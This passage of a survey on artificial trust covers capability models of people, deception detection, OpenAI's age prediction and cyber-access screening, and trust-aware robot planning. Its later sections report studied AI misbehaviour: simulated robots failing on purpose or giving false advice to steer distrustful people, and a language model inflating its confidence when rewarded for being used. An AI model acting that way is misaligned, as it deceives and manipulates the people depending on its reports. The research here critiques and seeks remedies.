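However, a wide interval under the first method means that the machine doesn't yet know the person's level, while under the second it can also mean that the person's results vary. In that case, more observations won't narrow it. A trust of 0.5 could therefore be a guess about a stranger, which is a reason to gather more evidence, or an accurate success rate for someone the machine knows well, which is a reason to have a backup.

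The formula also gives every level equal weight, regardless of the number of attempts at that level, so one lucky success at 0.9 would count as much as a hundred results at 0.4.

### Testing the model in both directions

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the human version of their model online with 284 people, using a simulated self-driving car. Participants read descriptions of four driving tasks and rated how much sensing and processing each required. They then watched 20- to 30-second clips in which the car succeeded or failed at three of the tasks. After each clip, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the car to do the fourth task.

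The table compares the model's predictions with those of two other models, using the average gap between predicted and reported trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | How it describes a task | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Capability model | Levels of sensing and processing | 0.196 |
| Soh and colleagues' probability rules (a Gaussian process) | Wording of the description | 0.220 |
| Linear model similar to OPTIMo | One level of trust for all tasks | 0.280 |

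The capability model's error was 11% lower than the second model's and 30% lower than the third's, but still equivalent to about 1.2 points on the seven-point scale.

Some of the advantage may come from better information, since only the capability model used the participants' own ratings of the tasks. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge that needing these subjective ratings is a drawback. The comparison also left out the hybrid model that performed best in Soh and colleagues' own tests.

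This experiment was about people's trust in a machine. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested a robot's trust in a person only in simulation. They gave a simulated trustee fixed levels of two unnamed capabilities and generated random tasks. The trustee usually succeeded when both capabilities were sufficient for the task and usually failed otherwise. The robot fitted its intervals to the success rates, and its estimates came closer to the true levels as the number of tasks grew.

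The simulation shows that the method can recover a person's capabilities if people behave as the model assumes. It doesn't test whether they do, because the researchers generated the results from nearly the same assumptions. Real people learn, tire and have bad days. The experiment with 284 people doesn't test this either. It measured how well the model predicts opinions of a car, but a robot needs to predict whether a person will succeed at a task.

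### Fatigue, attention and predictability

Past results are a poor guide when a person's ability changes during the job. After nine hours at the wheel, a driver may be less able than the morning's record suggests. In *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) cites ergonomics research to argue that machines should keep updating their plans because physical strain affects what people can do.

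The capability model could allow for fatigue by lowering the interval. Suppose the driver's interval is 0.4 to 0.8 when rested, and long hours lower both limits by 0.1. Trust for a task at 0.6 then falls from 0.50 to 0.25, even if the driver has not yet made a mistake. The 0.1 is hard to choose because it would have to come from data on how much capability this driver, or drivers in general, lose over a work shift.

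Attention can change within seconds. Suppose a driver reacts in time to 95% of hazards when looking at the road and 50% when looking away, and looks away a tenth of the time. The driver's overall success rate is about 90%, which is inaccurate for both states. A camera in the cab would let the software switch between the two rates, if the software could distinguish a distracted glance from a mirror check.

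Predictability matters even when two people have the same success rate. If one driver fails at a fifth of sharp bends, always in the rain, a vehicle following them needs to leave a larger gap only in wet weather. It would need to leave a larger gap all the time behind a driver who fails just as often but at random. The average success rate does not distinguish the two drivers, so the software would need to store the conditions of each failure as well as the number of failures.

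### Whether a person will do what they can

An accurate estimate of a person's ability doesn't show whether they will do a task. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates whether a teammate can do a task from whether they will. Whether they do it may depend on preference, effort, distance or habit. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023) listed ability, benevolence, integrity, capacity and preference as possible ingredients of artificial trust, but left open how relevant each is in human-AI teams.

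The same three researchers tested some of these ingredients in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (2024). In an online game, 54 people spent ten minutes fetching products in a simulated supermarket for two software agents, X and Z. Participants chose which agent's request to accept, and could then deliver the product, give up, or falsely report that they had collected it. The researchers measured participants' ability by their speed and number of steps, and also asked them to rate their own ability.

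These ratings correlated only weakly with speed (about 0.2) and not at all with the number of steps per task. Participants had never seen anyone else play, so they had little basis for judging themselves.

Fast players completed many more of X's requests, but this was almost inevitable in a game with a time limit. The share of X's requests a person completed was almost unrelated to their time per task and depended mainly on which agent they chose to help. About half of the 50 people who answered a question about their goals said they had picked products that looked easiest or were closest.

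The results suggest that ability affects how much people get done, while effort affects which tasks they choose. They don't show how well speed predicts failure at a hard task, because participants couldn't fail in the game through lack of skill. Very few participants lied or gave up, so the game was also a weak test of measures of honesty and commitment.

A person's willingness can also depend on how well the machine does its job. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023), Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues had another 54 people play two games in which they worked with a robot to move boxes out of a house. Some boxes were too heavy for one of them to carry alone. For half the participants, the robot began to fail in the second game. Its failures reduced people's trustworthiness towards the robot, their trust in it and how much they liked it.

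A robot that estimates people's ability by counting completed joint tasks could easily get it wrong. If people stop helping because the robot keeps failing, the count falls even though they can still carry boxes as well as before. The robot would need to include its own recent failures in the model to avoid mistaking the drop for a loss of ability.

A machine can ask people how willing they are to do a task instead of inferring it from their behaviour. In an experiment in Centeio Jorge's dissertation, 72 people worked with two simulated robots to rescue victims from dry ground and from water, where walking was slow and a warning sound kept beeping. Participants first rated their willingness to do each kind of task from 1 to 6. The average rating was 5.8 for dry ground and 3.8 for water. One robot used these ratings to plan who would do what, and the other gave everyone the same plan.

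Of the 64 people whose ratings varied between tasks, 56% would rather work again with the robot that had used their ratings, and 25% preferred the other robot. Those allowed to edit the plans made an average of 0.37 changes to the first robot's plans and 1.20 to the second's. Participants gave the two robots similar trust ratings. They thought willingness mattered more in a long collaboration than in a single mission, and most ranked it below getting the job done and doing it quickly.

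The experiment shows that people like a machine to take their preferences into account, but it is weaker evidence that stated willingness predicts behaviour. The researchers told participants to imagine that they disliked going into the water, so the ratings partly reflect the instructions. Every team also completed every mission, even when people had to do tasks they had rated low.

### Finding out that an estimate is wrong

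Centeio Jorge and colleagues argue that there is no ground truth for a person's trustworthiness, and suggest judging a model by whether it improves the team's performance and the person's satisfaction and trust. But a team can do well with a poor estimate of trustworthiness. A fast robot that underrates everyone and does most of the work itself might finish sooner than one that judges people correctly.

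A person's ability is easier to check than their overall trustworthiness, because a machine can compare its forecast with what happens when the person attempts the task. But it gets this evidence only if the person makes the attempt. Vinanzi and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps someone set a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot may offer to carry them and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery. If the person agrees, the robot gets no new evidence of how well they handle dishes, so its estimate can stay low even after they improve.

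The capability model has the same difficulty. After the driver's failure at 0.8, trust for any task at 0.8 or above is zero. If the software gives the driver only tasks for which trust is above zero, the driver can practise for months without changing the estimate. Centeio Jorge warns that giving machines the power to distrust people could harm them or undermine their autonomy. One safeguard would be to let people retry the tasks they are not trusted with where a mistake would do little harm, such as on an empty test track.

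## Estimating whether a person is honest and means well

The follower could learn the driver's ability from practice on an empty track, but not the driver's intentions. Suppose one driver in 100 plans to steal the follower's cargo, and thieves drive as well as honest drivers until the day of the theft. Thieves and honest drivers are then equally likely to complete a trip without fault, so after 300 faultless trips the chance that this driver is a thief is still 1%. By then the follower's estimate of the driver's ability will have risen close to the maximum, and that estimate would be higher for a skilled thief than for a clumsy honest driver.

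The software can learn whether a driver is honest only from actions that thieves and honest drivers take at different rates. If thieves switch off the follower's location reports on 30% of trips and honest drivers do so on 1%, seeing it once raises the chance that the driver is a thief from 1% to about 23%, so the driver is still probably honest.

### A robot that learns whom to believe

In 2011, the psychologists Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman used a simple game to test whether young children take an adviser's honesty into account. In the experiment, 90 children aged three, four or five watched an adult advise someone which of two boxes held a sticker. The adult was either a helper, who pointed to the right box, or a trickster, who pointed to the wrong one. The same adult then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds treated helpers and tricksters differently. Vanderbilt and colleagues attributed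 this to theory of mind, the ability to understand that other people have beliefs and intentions different from one's own.

In 2016, Patacchiola and Cangelosi modelled the game as a Bayesian network, a set of variables with probabilities that link each one to the variables that influence it. Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, built the network into the humanoid robot Pepper. The network has four variables, each of which is either *a* or *b*, the two places where the sticker can be.

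| Variable | Meaning | Influenced by |
|---|---|---|
| X_I | Where the informant believes the sticker is | |
| Y_I | Where the informant points | X_I |
| X_R | Where the robot believes the sticker is | |
| Y_R | Where the robot searches | X_R and Y_I |

The robot recognises people by their faces and keeps a separate network for each. It first plays six rounds with each person, three with the sticker in each place, and always follows the hint.

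Suppose the informant puts the sticker at *b* and points to *a*. The robot searches *a* and finds nothing. With a mature theory of mind, it records that the informant believed the sticker was at *b* but pointed to *a*. Vinanzi and colleagues also built an immature version, which assumes that people point to where they believe the sticker is. This version records that the informant believed the sticker was at *a*, so it never learns that the informant is deceptive.

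After six rounds with a trickster, the mature robot has seen three hints towards *a*, all given when the trickster believed *b*. The published probabilities match these counts if every count starts at 1 instead of 0, a common way to avoid certainty after only a few observations. The next time the trickster points to *a*, the probability that they believe *b* is therefore (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8.

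The robot doesn't know where the sticker is, so it averages over both possibilities. It has seen this person point to *a* three times with the sticker at *b*, which gives a probability of 0.8 for searching *b*. It has never seen them point to *a* with the sticker at *a*, so the probability in that case is 0.5. The average is 0.65, so the robot searches *b* and finds the sticker.

| When the informant points to *a* | Helper, either robot | Trickster, mature robot | Trickster, immature robot |
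|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the informant believes *a* | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probability of searching *a* | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A consistent trickster knows where the sticker is, unlike someone who guesses, yet a plain success rate would rank the trickster lower. Once the robot has identified the trickster's pattern, it can learn as much from a false hint as from a true one.

The mature robot behaved like the five-year-olds and the immature one like the younger children. This was almost bound to happen, because the researchers had built the difference into how each version recorded a false hint. The test with Pepper shows that the whole system works, from recognising faces to choosing where to search. The test is weak evidence that the robot could detect real deceivers, since the researchers had told each participant either always to help the robot or always to trick it. They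 don't report how many people took part.

According to Vinanzi and colleagues, the robot starts to distrust a person only when that person's misleading hints outnumber their helpful ones. A deceiver would therefore do much better by starting out honest. After six honest hints, they could mislead the robot six times in a row without losing its trust.

The robot could also mistake an honest error for deception. Vinanzi and colleagues say that estimating the informant's belief lets the robot distinguish the two, but the mature version treats every misleading hint as deception. That works in the game because the informants place the sticker themselves and so know where it is. If the convoy driver reported that a blocked road was clear, the software would also have to consider whether the driver's map was out of date.

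### What past deceivers teach a robot about strangers

Vinanzi and colleagues also gave the robot a way to judge people it has never met. It builds a network for each stranger from memories of other people, and surprising memories count for more. The importance of a memory is:

importance = |information in the event − average information in that person's events| ÷ (time since the event + 1)

The information in an event is −log₂ of its probability, so rarer events carry more information. The robot forgets memories with an importance of 0.005 or less. It keeps one copy of memories with an importance above 0.005 and up to 0.3, two copies of those above 0.3 and up to 0.6, and three copies of those above 0.6.

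Suppose someone gave ten hints four time steps ago, nine honest and one false. If we count each hint only as honest or false, the false one carries 3.32 bits of information, compared with an average of 0.47. Its importance is therefore 2.85 ÷ 5 = 0.57, and the robot keeps two copies of it. Each honest hint has an importance of about 0.06, so the robot keeps one copy of each. The false hint now makes up two of 11 memories instead of one of ten.

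When the robot meets a new person, it draws five memories at random, with more important memories more likely to be chosen. It adds a mirror image of each so that neither hiding place has an advantage. In simulations, Vinanzi and colleagues introduced the robot to groups of eight informants that ranged from all helpers to all tricksters. It tended to trust the next person if it had mostly met helpers and to distrust them if it had mostly met tricksters.

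When a robot knows nothing else about a stranger, its past experience with other people is a reasonable starting point, like the 1% share of thieves in the convoy example. But an honest stranger then has to make up for other people's lies, and the people the robot has met may be nothing like those it meets next.

### Body language

A machine that has no history with someone might look for signs of their intentions in how they behave. Lee, Knox and colleagues (2013), in *Computationally modeling interpersonal trust*, tried this with 112 students at Northeastern University in Boston. Pairs of strangers talked for five minutes and then played a game for money in separate rooms. Each player had four tokens, worth $1 each to the player or $2 each to the partner. Each would get $4 if both kept all their tokens and $8 if both gave them all away. Lee and colleagues measured a student's trust in the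 partner by how many tokens the student gave.

Their earlier research had linked four cues to lower trust: touching the face, touching the hands, crossing the arms and leaning back. No single cue was a useful predictor, but students who often showed the whole set gave fewer tokens. When a remotely controlled robot made the same gestures, people rated it less trustworthy and gave it fewer tokens.

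The computer model's inputs were how often and for how long both partners showed the cues, and how often several low-trust cues occurred close together. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual number of tokens.

| Method of prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Final model | 0.71 |
| Model without the order of the cues | 0.74 |
| Always guessing two tokens | 0.83 |
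| The students' own predictions about their partners | 1.00 |
| Random guessing | 1.46 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the model did better than the students, who underestimated their partners' generosity. Always guessing two tokens also did better than the students, without any information about the partner. Comparing the model with this constant guess is a better test of whether body language helps, and the model improved on it by only 0.12 tokens. When the model didn't use the order of the cues, the improvement was not statistically significant.

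Even the 0.12 is probably too high. Lee and colleagues looked for revealing sequences in data from 72 of the same students, then tried several kinds of new features and kept the kind that reduced the error. Choosing features by their results on the test data usually makes a model look more accurate than it would be with new people.

The cues also depended on the situation. In another study, the researchers told 32 students that people gave one token on average. Smiling, leaning forward, open arms and arms in the lap were then associated with greater generosity. Adding these cues to the model worsened its predictions for the original students. A machine trained on friendly conversations between students might therefore misjudge people at a job interview or a border crossing.

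*Nonverbal Behaviors “Speak” Relational Messages of Dominance, Trust, and Composure* (2021) had even less success. It tested whether features of the voice, face and head predicted how much members of a group trusted one another. The best computer model was right 66% of the time, and no feature predicted distrust. One explanation it offers is that people who had just met knew little about one another and gave everyone similar ratings.

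None of this work measured honesty directly. A student who kept all four tokens may have been greedy, or may have expected the partner to be greedy. Both students would behave the same way in the game, but only the greedy one would have bad intentions. Human coders also marked every gesture on video, which a robot would have to do by itself. Anyone who knows the four cues can also avoid showing them.

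### Language models as judges of people

Language models judge people from text, such as a loan application or a reference. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* describes a study of these judgments by Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover, who first released it in 2025 and published it in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in 2026. They ran 43,200 simulated trials with five language models in five scenarios, varying the described person's competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as age, gender and religion. They measured how far the model's decision relied on the person, which they call effective trust.

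In most cases, the models put more trust in people described as more competent, benevolent and honest, much like human judges do. Age, religion and gender sometimes also affected the decision, especially when it involved money. The models differed, and sometimes neither a person's described trustworthiness nor their demographic traits predicted trust well. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore change who gets a loan without changing its lending rules.

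This method is good at exposing bias, because a researcher can change only the applicant's religion and see whether the amount the model offers changes. It shows much less about whether the model can detect dishonesty, because the description states how honest the applicant is. Real applicants describe themselves, and a fraudster would probably sound as honest as anyone else.

*Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* (Plebe, 2026) tested how 19 models decide which of several agents to entrust with a task, given written feedback on how the agents performed. The models also completed a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's general tendency to trust. Nearly all of them scored high, but the scores did not predict their decisions. Llama-2-7B scored low but trusted generously whatever the evidence, while Qwen2.5-7B scored high but was cautious. GPT-4o-mini adjusted its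 decisions to signs of competence. Models made better use of the evidence when they had a memory of how each agent had done on that kind of task.

Plebe's study supports Lerman and Dover's finding that models differ widely, but it is not a replication, because it varied the agents' capability, reliability and willingness and deliberately left out moral qualities such as integrity. The models tested are well behind current ones, so the results are more useful for deciding how to test a model than for predicting how today's models behave. Asking a model how trusting it is would be a poor test, since its answer can be the opposite of what it does.

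### How AI services decide who gets more

Companies already make decisions of this kind about their users. OpenAI estimates whether each ChatGPT user is under 18 and checks the identity of people who want more help with cybersecurity than ordinary users get.

A user may lie about their age, as a 15-year-old who wants the adult version of ChatGPT has reason to do. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, published in January 2026, lists the signals its system uses: the age of the account, the times of day when someone is usually active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, which sets out the current rules, adds the general topics people talk about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user entered. If the system can't determine someone's age, it treats them as under 18, according to Android Authority.

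Users the system places in the teen version keep their accounts, but ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. Predictions can change, so the system may move an adult into the teen version after months of normal use. The adult then gets an email and a prompt to prove their age with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. A company called Persona does the check and deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it.

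In January, OpenAI promised that adults placed in the teen version by mistake would always have a fast way to correct this. The current rules guarantee a fast correction only to adults who were moved out of the adult version by a new prediction. Other adults have to check whether their account offers verification.

In cybersecurity, a request to find weaknesses in a program may come from its owner or from a thief. OpenAI handles this problem with Daybreak, a scheme with two levels of access above the standard one.

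| Level | Who can have it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Nothing; the usual safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals from models such as GPT-6 Sol, for work such as analysing malware |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals cannot apply | Fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |

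Applicants need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check that includes a government ID.

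An identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends to do. It can still discourage misuse, because people behave differently when a company knows their name, and it makes it harder for banned users to return under a new name. The security key protects against a thief taking over a trustworthy person's account. OpenAI also limits what a dishonest user can do once approved. Reduced refusals are off by default, some safeguards always remain, and users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

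Applicants who fail the check have little recourse. Some can try again, but OpenAI says that its support staff cannot overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user posted an earlier reply in which support staff said there were no retries or appeals. Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, described having access since April and then failing on a new personal account, despite passing Persona's identity check. These two personal accounts don't show how common such problems are, but OpenAI has acknowledged at least one error in its verification process. After correcting it, OpenAI removed the affected individuals' Blue access, apologised and invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

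### Why most flagged people are innocent

Even a good detector of bad intentions will mostly flag harmless people if few users mean harm. For example, if 20 of a service's 1,000 users intend harm, a detector that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 18 harmful users and 49 harmless ones.

| | Intend harm | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
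| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged users, or 27%, intend harm. Harmless users are so much more common that the 5% of them who are flagged outnumber the 90% of harmful users who are flagged. If only one user in 1,000 intended harm, about 2% of flagged users would be harmful.

Catching more of the harmful users would barely raise the share of flagged people who are harmful. A detector that caught all 20 would still flag 49 harmless people, so the share would be only 29%. Cutting the percentage of harmless people flagged from 5% to 1% would raise the share to 65%.

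Whether 27% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. The detector flags about 2.7 harmless users for every harmful one. That may be acceptable if the system asks flagged users for more information, but not if it reports them to the police. Similarly, a wrong age prediction does less harm to an adult if the account keeps working and the adult can correct the mistake in a few minutes.

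Age is also much easier to check than intent, because a birth certificate can show whether someone is 18, but no document shows that a security researcher means well. A service that screens for bad intentions therefore has no simple way to clear the 49 harmless people it has flagged.

The 90% detection rate is unlikely to last, because people who intend harm have a reason to learn what the detector looks for and avoid it. If this cut the rate to 30%, the service would flag six of them and still flag 49 harmless users, who had no reason to change their behaviour. Only 11% of flagged users would intend harm.

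### Bias, consent and the right to object

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 200 of the 980 harmless users work night shifts, and the detector treats activity at night as suspicious. It might wrongly flag 30 of these 200 (15%) and only 19 of the other 780 (2.4%). The overall rate would still be 5%. To find this difference, the company must compare error rates between groups, which may require it to collect information about age, religion or working life that users would rather keep private.

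OpenAI uses the time of day as a signal of age, so its estimates could also be wrong more often for people with unusual hours, although the company doesn't say which hours suggest a younger user. Leaving out sensitive traits wouldn't guarantee fairness, because a model that isn't given someone's religion may still infer it from the days they don't work.

The checks that correct mistakes also reduce privacy. Users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can verify it instead, if that option is available, but they have to give Persona a selfie or an ID. Deleting these within a week reduces the risk of a leak, but an adult who refuses to provide them has to accept the teen version if the prediction is wrong. People can also email OpenAI to object to the use of their data for age prediction.

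People in public places may have no choice about being assessed. In a 2026 review, Vinanzi and colleagues mention shop robots that could estimate trust to spot suspicious behaviour. A ChatGPT user has an account, is told when their age category changes and can respond, but a shopper whom a robot rates as untrustworthy without telling them might notice only that a guard keeps following them.

There is still a good case for screening, because the alternatives treat everyone alike. In the example with 1,000 users, helping everyone would include the 20 who intend harm, and refusing everyone would deny help to 980 harmless people. Screening would miss two harmful users and wrongly flag 49 harmless ones. In cybersecurity, refusing everyone would also leave defenders without tools that attackers may get elsewhere. Giving people different levels of access is less severe than banning them, since someone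 who doesn't qualify for Daybreak can still use ChatGPT.

The case against estimating a person's honesty and intentions is strongest when the same people are misjudged repeatedly. A researcher whom a system wrongly distrusts may lose work to competitors with better access, and has no chance to show that they would have used that access well. If several companies rely on the same identity service or the same signals, one error could shut that person out everywhere. The total number of errors doesn't capture this harm, because wrongly refusing the same 49 people every month does more damage than wrongly refusing 49 different people each month.

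Letting applicants contest a decision would limit this damage, but explaining a refusal in detail could teach deceivers how to pass. Companies could instead tell applicants what kind of evidence would help, such as a letter from an employer or a client's permission to test a system. They could also keep the signals secret but let a reviewer who can see them overturn mistakes. OpenAI's support staff currently cannot overturn the result when a security researcher fails the check.

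## Choosing a machine's actions when it models the person's trust

A driver who distrusts the follower may take over at a difficult junction that the follower could have handled. Software that can predict this can also plan for it, perhaps by handling some easier junctions first. The software's actions change the driver's trust, which affects what the driver lets the software do next.

### Planning with hidden trust

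Engineers usually treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to plan when part of the situation is hidden. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything the model needs to predict what happens next. The state has a visible part, such as which objects are still on a table, and a hidden part, the person's trust. The machine assigns a probability to each level of trust and repeats four steps:

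1. For each available action, it predicts how likely the person is to intervene.
2. It predicts how the action would affect the task and the person's later trust.
3. It adds the reward it expects now to the rewards it expects later, usually counting later ones slightly less, and takes the action with the highest total.
4. It observes whether the person intervened and whether the action worked, and updates its probabilities.

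Suppose a robot that never drops anything has to move a bottle, worth 1 point, and a wine glass, worth 3. It gets nothing for an object if the person steps in. The person always lets it move the bottle, but lets it move the glass only 40% of the time before seeing it move the bottle, and 60% of the time afterward.

- glass first: 0.4 × 3 + 1 = 2.2
- bottle first: 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8

A robot that looked only one step ahead would start with the glass, because 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 is more than 1. Trust matters in this calculation only because it changes what the person does about the glass.

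### Clearing a table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a planner of this kind using a table that held three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The person could let the robot take each object or step in and move it themselves.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
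| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers built the model from data on 222 people who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene and rated their trust after each object. They then tested the planner with 201 other people online and 20 who worked with a real robot. About half of each group had a robot that used the planner, and the rest had one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. The planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Both robots always succeeded, and the planner estimated trust without being given anyone's ratings.

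The planner scored significantly higher in both experiments because people intervened less. Online, the intervention rate was 54% lower for the can and 31% lower for the glass. With the real robot, nobody intervened on the can, and the rate for the glass was 71% lower.

Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two groups. The planner did better because people had seen it succeed before it reached for the glass, not because they trusted it more overall. A fixed rule of taking the safest objects first would have produced much the same order without any estimate of trust. Chen and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their experiments don't show that the robot needed to track each person's trust.

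Starting with easy objects doesn't always build trust. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves and could ask its supervisor for help. In the paper's model, fitted to data from 33 people, success with an easy object never restored lost trust, while success with a hard one restored it 64% of the time. The estimates for people with low trust were imprecise, but they suggest that Chen's strategy would help little here.

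The best plan in this task was for the robot never to ask for help with easy objects, and to ask for help with hard ones unless the probability of high trust was above 0.73. Another 18 people worked with a robot that followed this plan and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the planner and 69 without it. Mangalindan and Srivastava found a similar advantage, 65.75 against 57, for a planner that also tracked how busy the supervisor was, but only five people took part.

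The robot's gain probably came from predicting when a supervisor would interrupt, and much less from building trust. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, an interruption earned nothing and asking for help earned 1. The robot succeeded with 75% of hard objects, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Supervisors allowed 94% of attempts when their trust was high and 43% when it was low, so an attempt was worth 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. If only immediate reward counted, attempting would be better than asking once the probability of high trust passed about 0.73. The full plan had the same threshold, so future trust hardly affected it.

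### When more trust lowers performance

If the robot is likely to fail, the team does better when the person intervenes. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that dropped the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try scores an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points. If an earlier success with a bottle raises the chance that the person lets it try from 40% to 60%, the expected loss grows from 3.1 to 4.7 points.

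They then gave the simulated robot the option of failing on purpose, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The planner began with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would probably step in when it reached for the glass. If the person intervened on the can, it did not fail on purpose. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust.

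The difference is statistically significant, but no people took part. The simulation shows that deliberate failure helps if people react as the model predicts and the bottles are worth little. The robot also could not speak. One that could might instead warn the person that it would probably drop the glass.

### Gaining from false advice

Speech gives a planner other ways to influence people. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts a series of sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before going in. Their costs combine injury and lost time:

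| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The robot's planner uses the Beta model to predict trust, which it treats as the probability that the person follows the robot's advice. The outcome depends heavily on what a distrustful person does instead. Guo and colleagues compared a person who does the opposite of the robot's recommendation with one who ignores it and uses their own judgement.

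Suppose trust is 0.3 and the robot is sure there is a threat. A person using their own judgement would wear the gear half the time. The expected costs are:

| When not following the advice, the person | Robot recommends gear | Robot recommends no gear |
|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | 95.3 | 75.7 |
| Uses their own judgement | 78.2 | 92.9 |

If the person does the opposite of what the robot advises, false advice saves 19.6 points because it makes them more likely to wear the gear. Once they find the threat, they trust the robot even less, which makes false advice more effective at the next site. If the person uses their own judgement, false advice only worsens the result.

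In this example, the robot and the person share the goal of avoiding injuries and delay. The robot gives false advice because the planner compares only the results of its messages and gives no weight to whether they are true. The simulation doesn't show how often real people do the opposite of what a robot recommends.

The incentive is stronger when a machine earns more by being used. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analysed an AI agent that reports high or low confidence before each task. The user then either does the task themselves or pays the agent to do it, even if it fails. They proved that honest reporting cannot be stable in a two-round version of the game. If users believed every report, they would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate its confidence without losing its reputation.

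They then gave a language model the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, the incentive raised its overconfidence from about 10 percentage points to 19.

A simulated user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of the benefit of working with an honest agent. Knowing how the model tended to report would have recovered less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained enough information to separate easy tasks from hard ones. Users can't generally solve the problem by treating low reports as better signs than high ones, because Arghal and colleagues show that this can be true only if users believe that honest agents are in the minority.

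### Rewarding the robot for gaining trust

Guo, Shi and Yang's remedy was to add a bonus whenever the robot's action raises trust, which in their model happens only when its advice turns out to be right:

reward = task reward + bonus if trust rises

The bonus shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the fifteenth, which is the last. In the example above, 30 points would outweigh the 19.6 points that false advice saves immediately, but 6 would not. The bonus works best early in a mission, when trust is not far below 0.5. At the last site, the robot still gives false advice to a distrustful person.

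The table shows the average cost of a mission when trust starts at 0.33 and the robot detects threats accurately.

| Robot's assumption about a distrustful person | Person does the opposite | Person uses their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite, no bonus | 768 | 809 |
| Does the opposite, with bonus | 833 | 763 |
| Uses their own judgement, no bonus | 878 | 711 |

The bonus raises the mission cost by 65 points if people really do the opposite, as the robot assumes, and lowers it by 46 if they don't. It therefore gives some protection when the robot's model of the person is wrong. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus made almost no difference if the robot's assumption was right (the cost was 801 with it and 798 without).

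The size of this bonus was a guess. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced it with one that limits how much task performance the robot can sacrifice. They assign a value to every state of trust and pay the robot for the change in value at each step:

bonus = γ × value of the new state − value of the old state

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the planner gives to a reward one step later. When the planner adds up the discounted bonuses, the intermediate values cancel out, so the total depends only on the first and last states. The robot therefore cannot earn extra by repeatedly losing trust and winning it back. If the total bonus differs by at most ε points between the best and worst possible endings, the robot will never give up more than ε points of task reward to earn a larger bonus.

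This limit also restricts how strongly the bonus can encourage honesty. With 15 sites and no discounting, an ε of 30 allows 2 points for each accurate recommendation, far less than the 19.6 points that false advice saves in the example. An ε of 300 allows 20 points, slightly more than the immediate saving. In the 2023 simulations, the robot gave honest advice in more situations when ε was 30 and in most situations when it was 300.

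The guarantee requires a fixed number of rounds and a person whose behaviour depends in a stable way on the current state and the robot's action. It limits only how far the robot's task performance can fall below that of the best plan, including whatever that plan gained from false advice. It does not ensure that the robot is honest.

### Maximum, calibrated or sufficient trust

In these simulations, rewarding trust encourages accurate advice because only accurate advice raises trust. Real people also respond to what a robot says about its mistakes. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) analysed 16 people who sent robots to deliver medicine and read a message after each failure. The table gives the estimated probability of high trust after the message.

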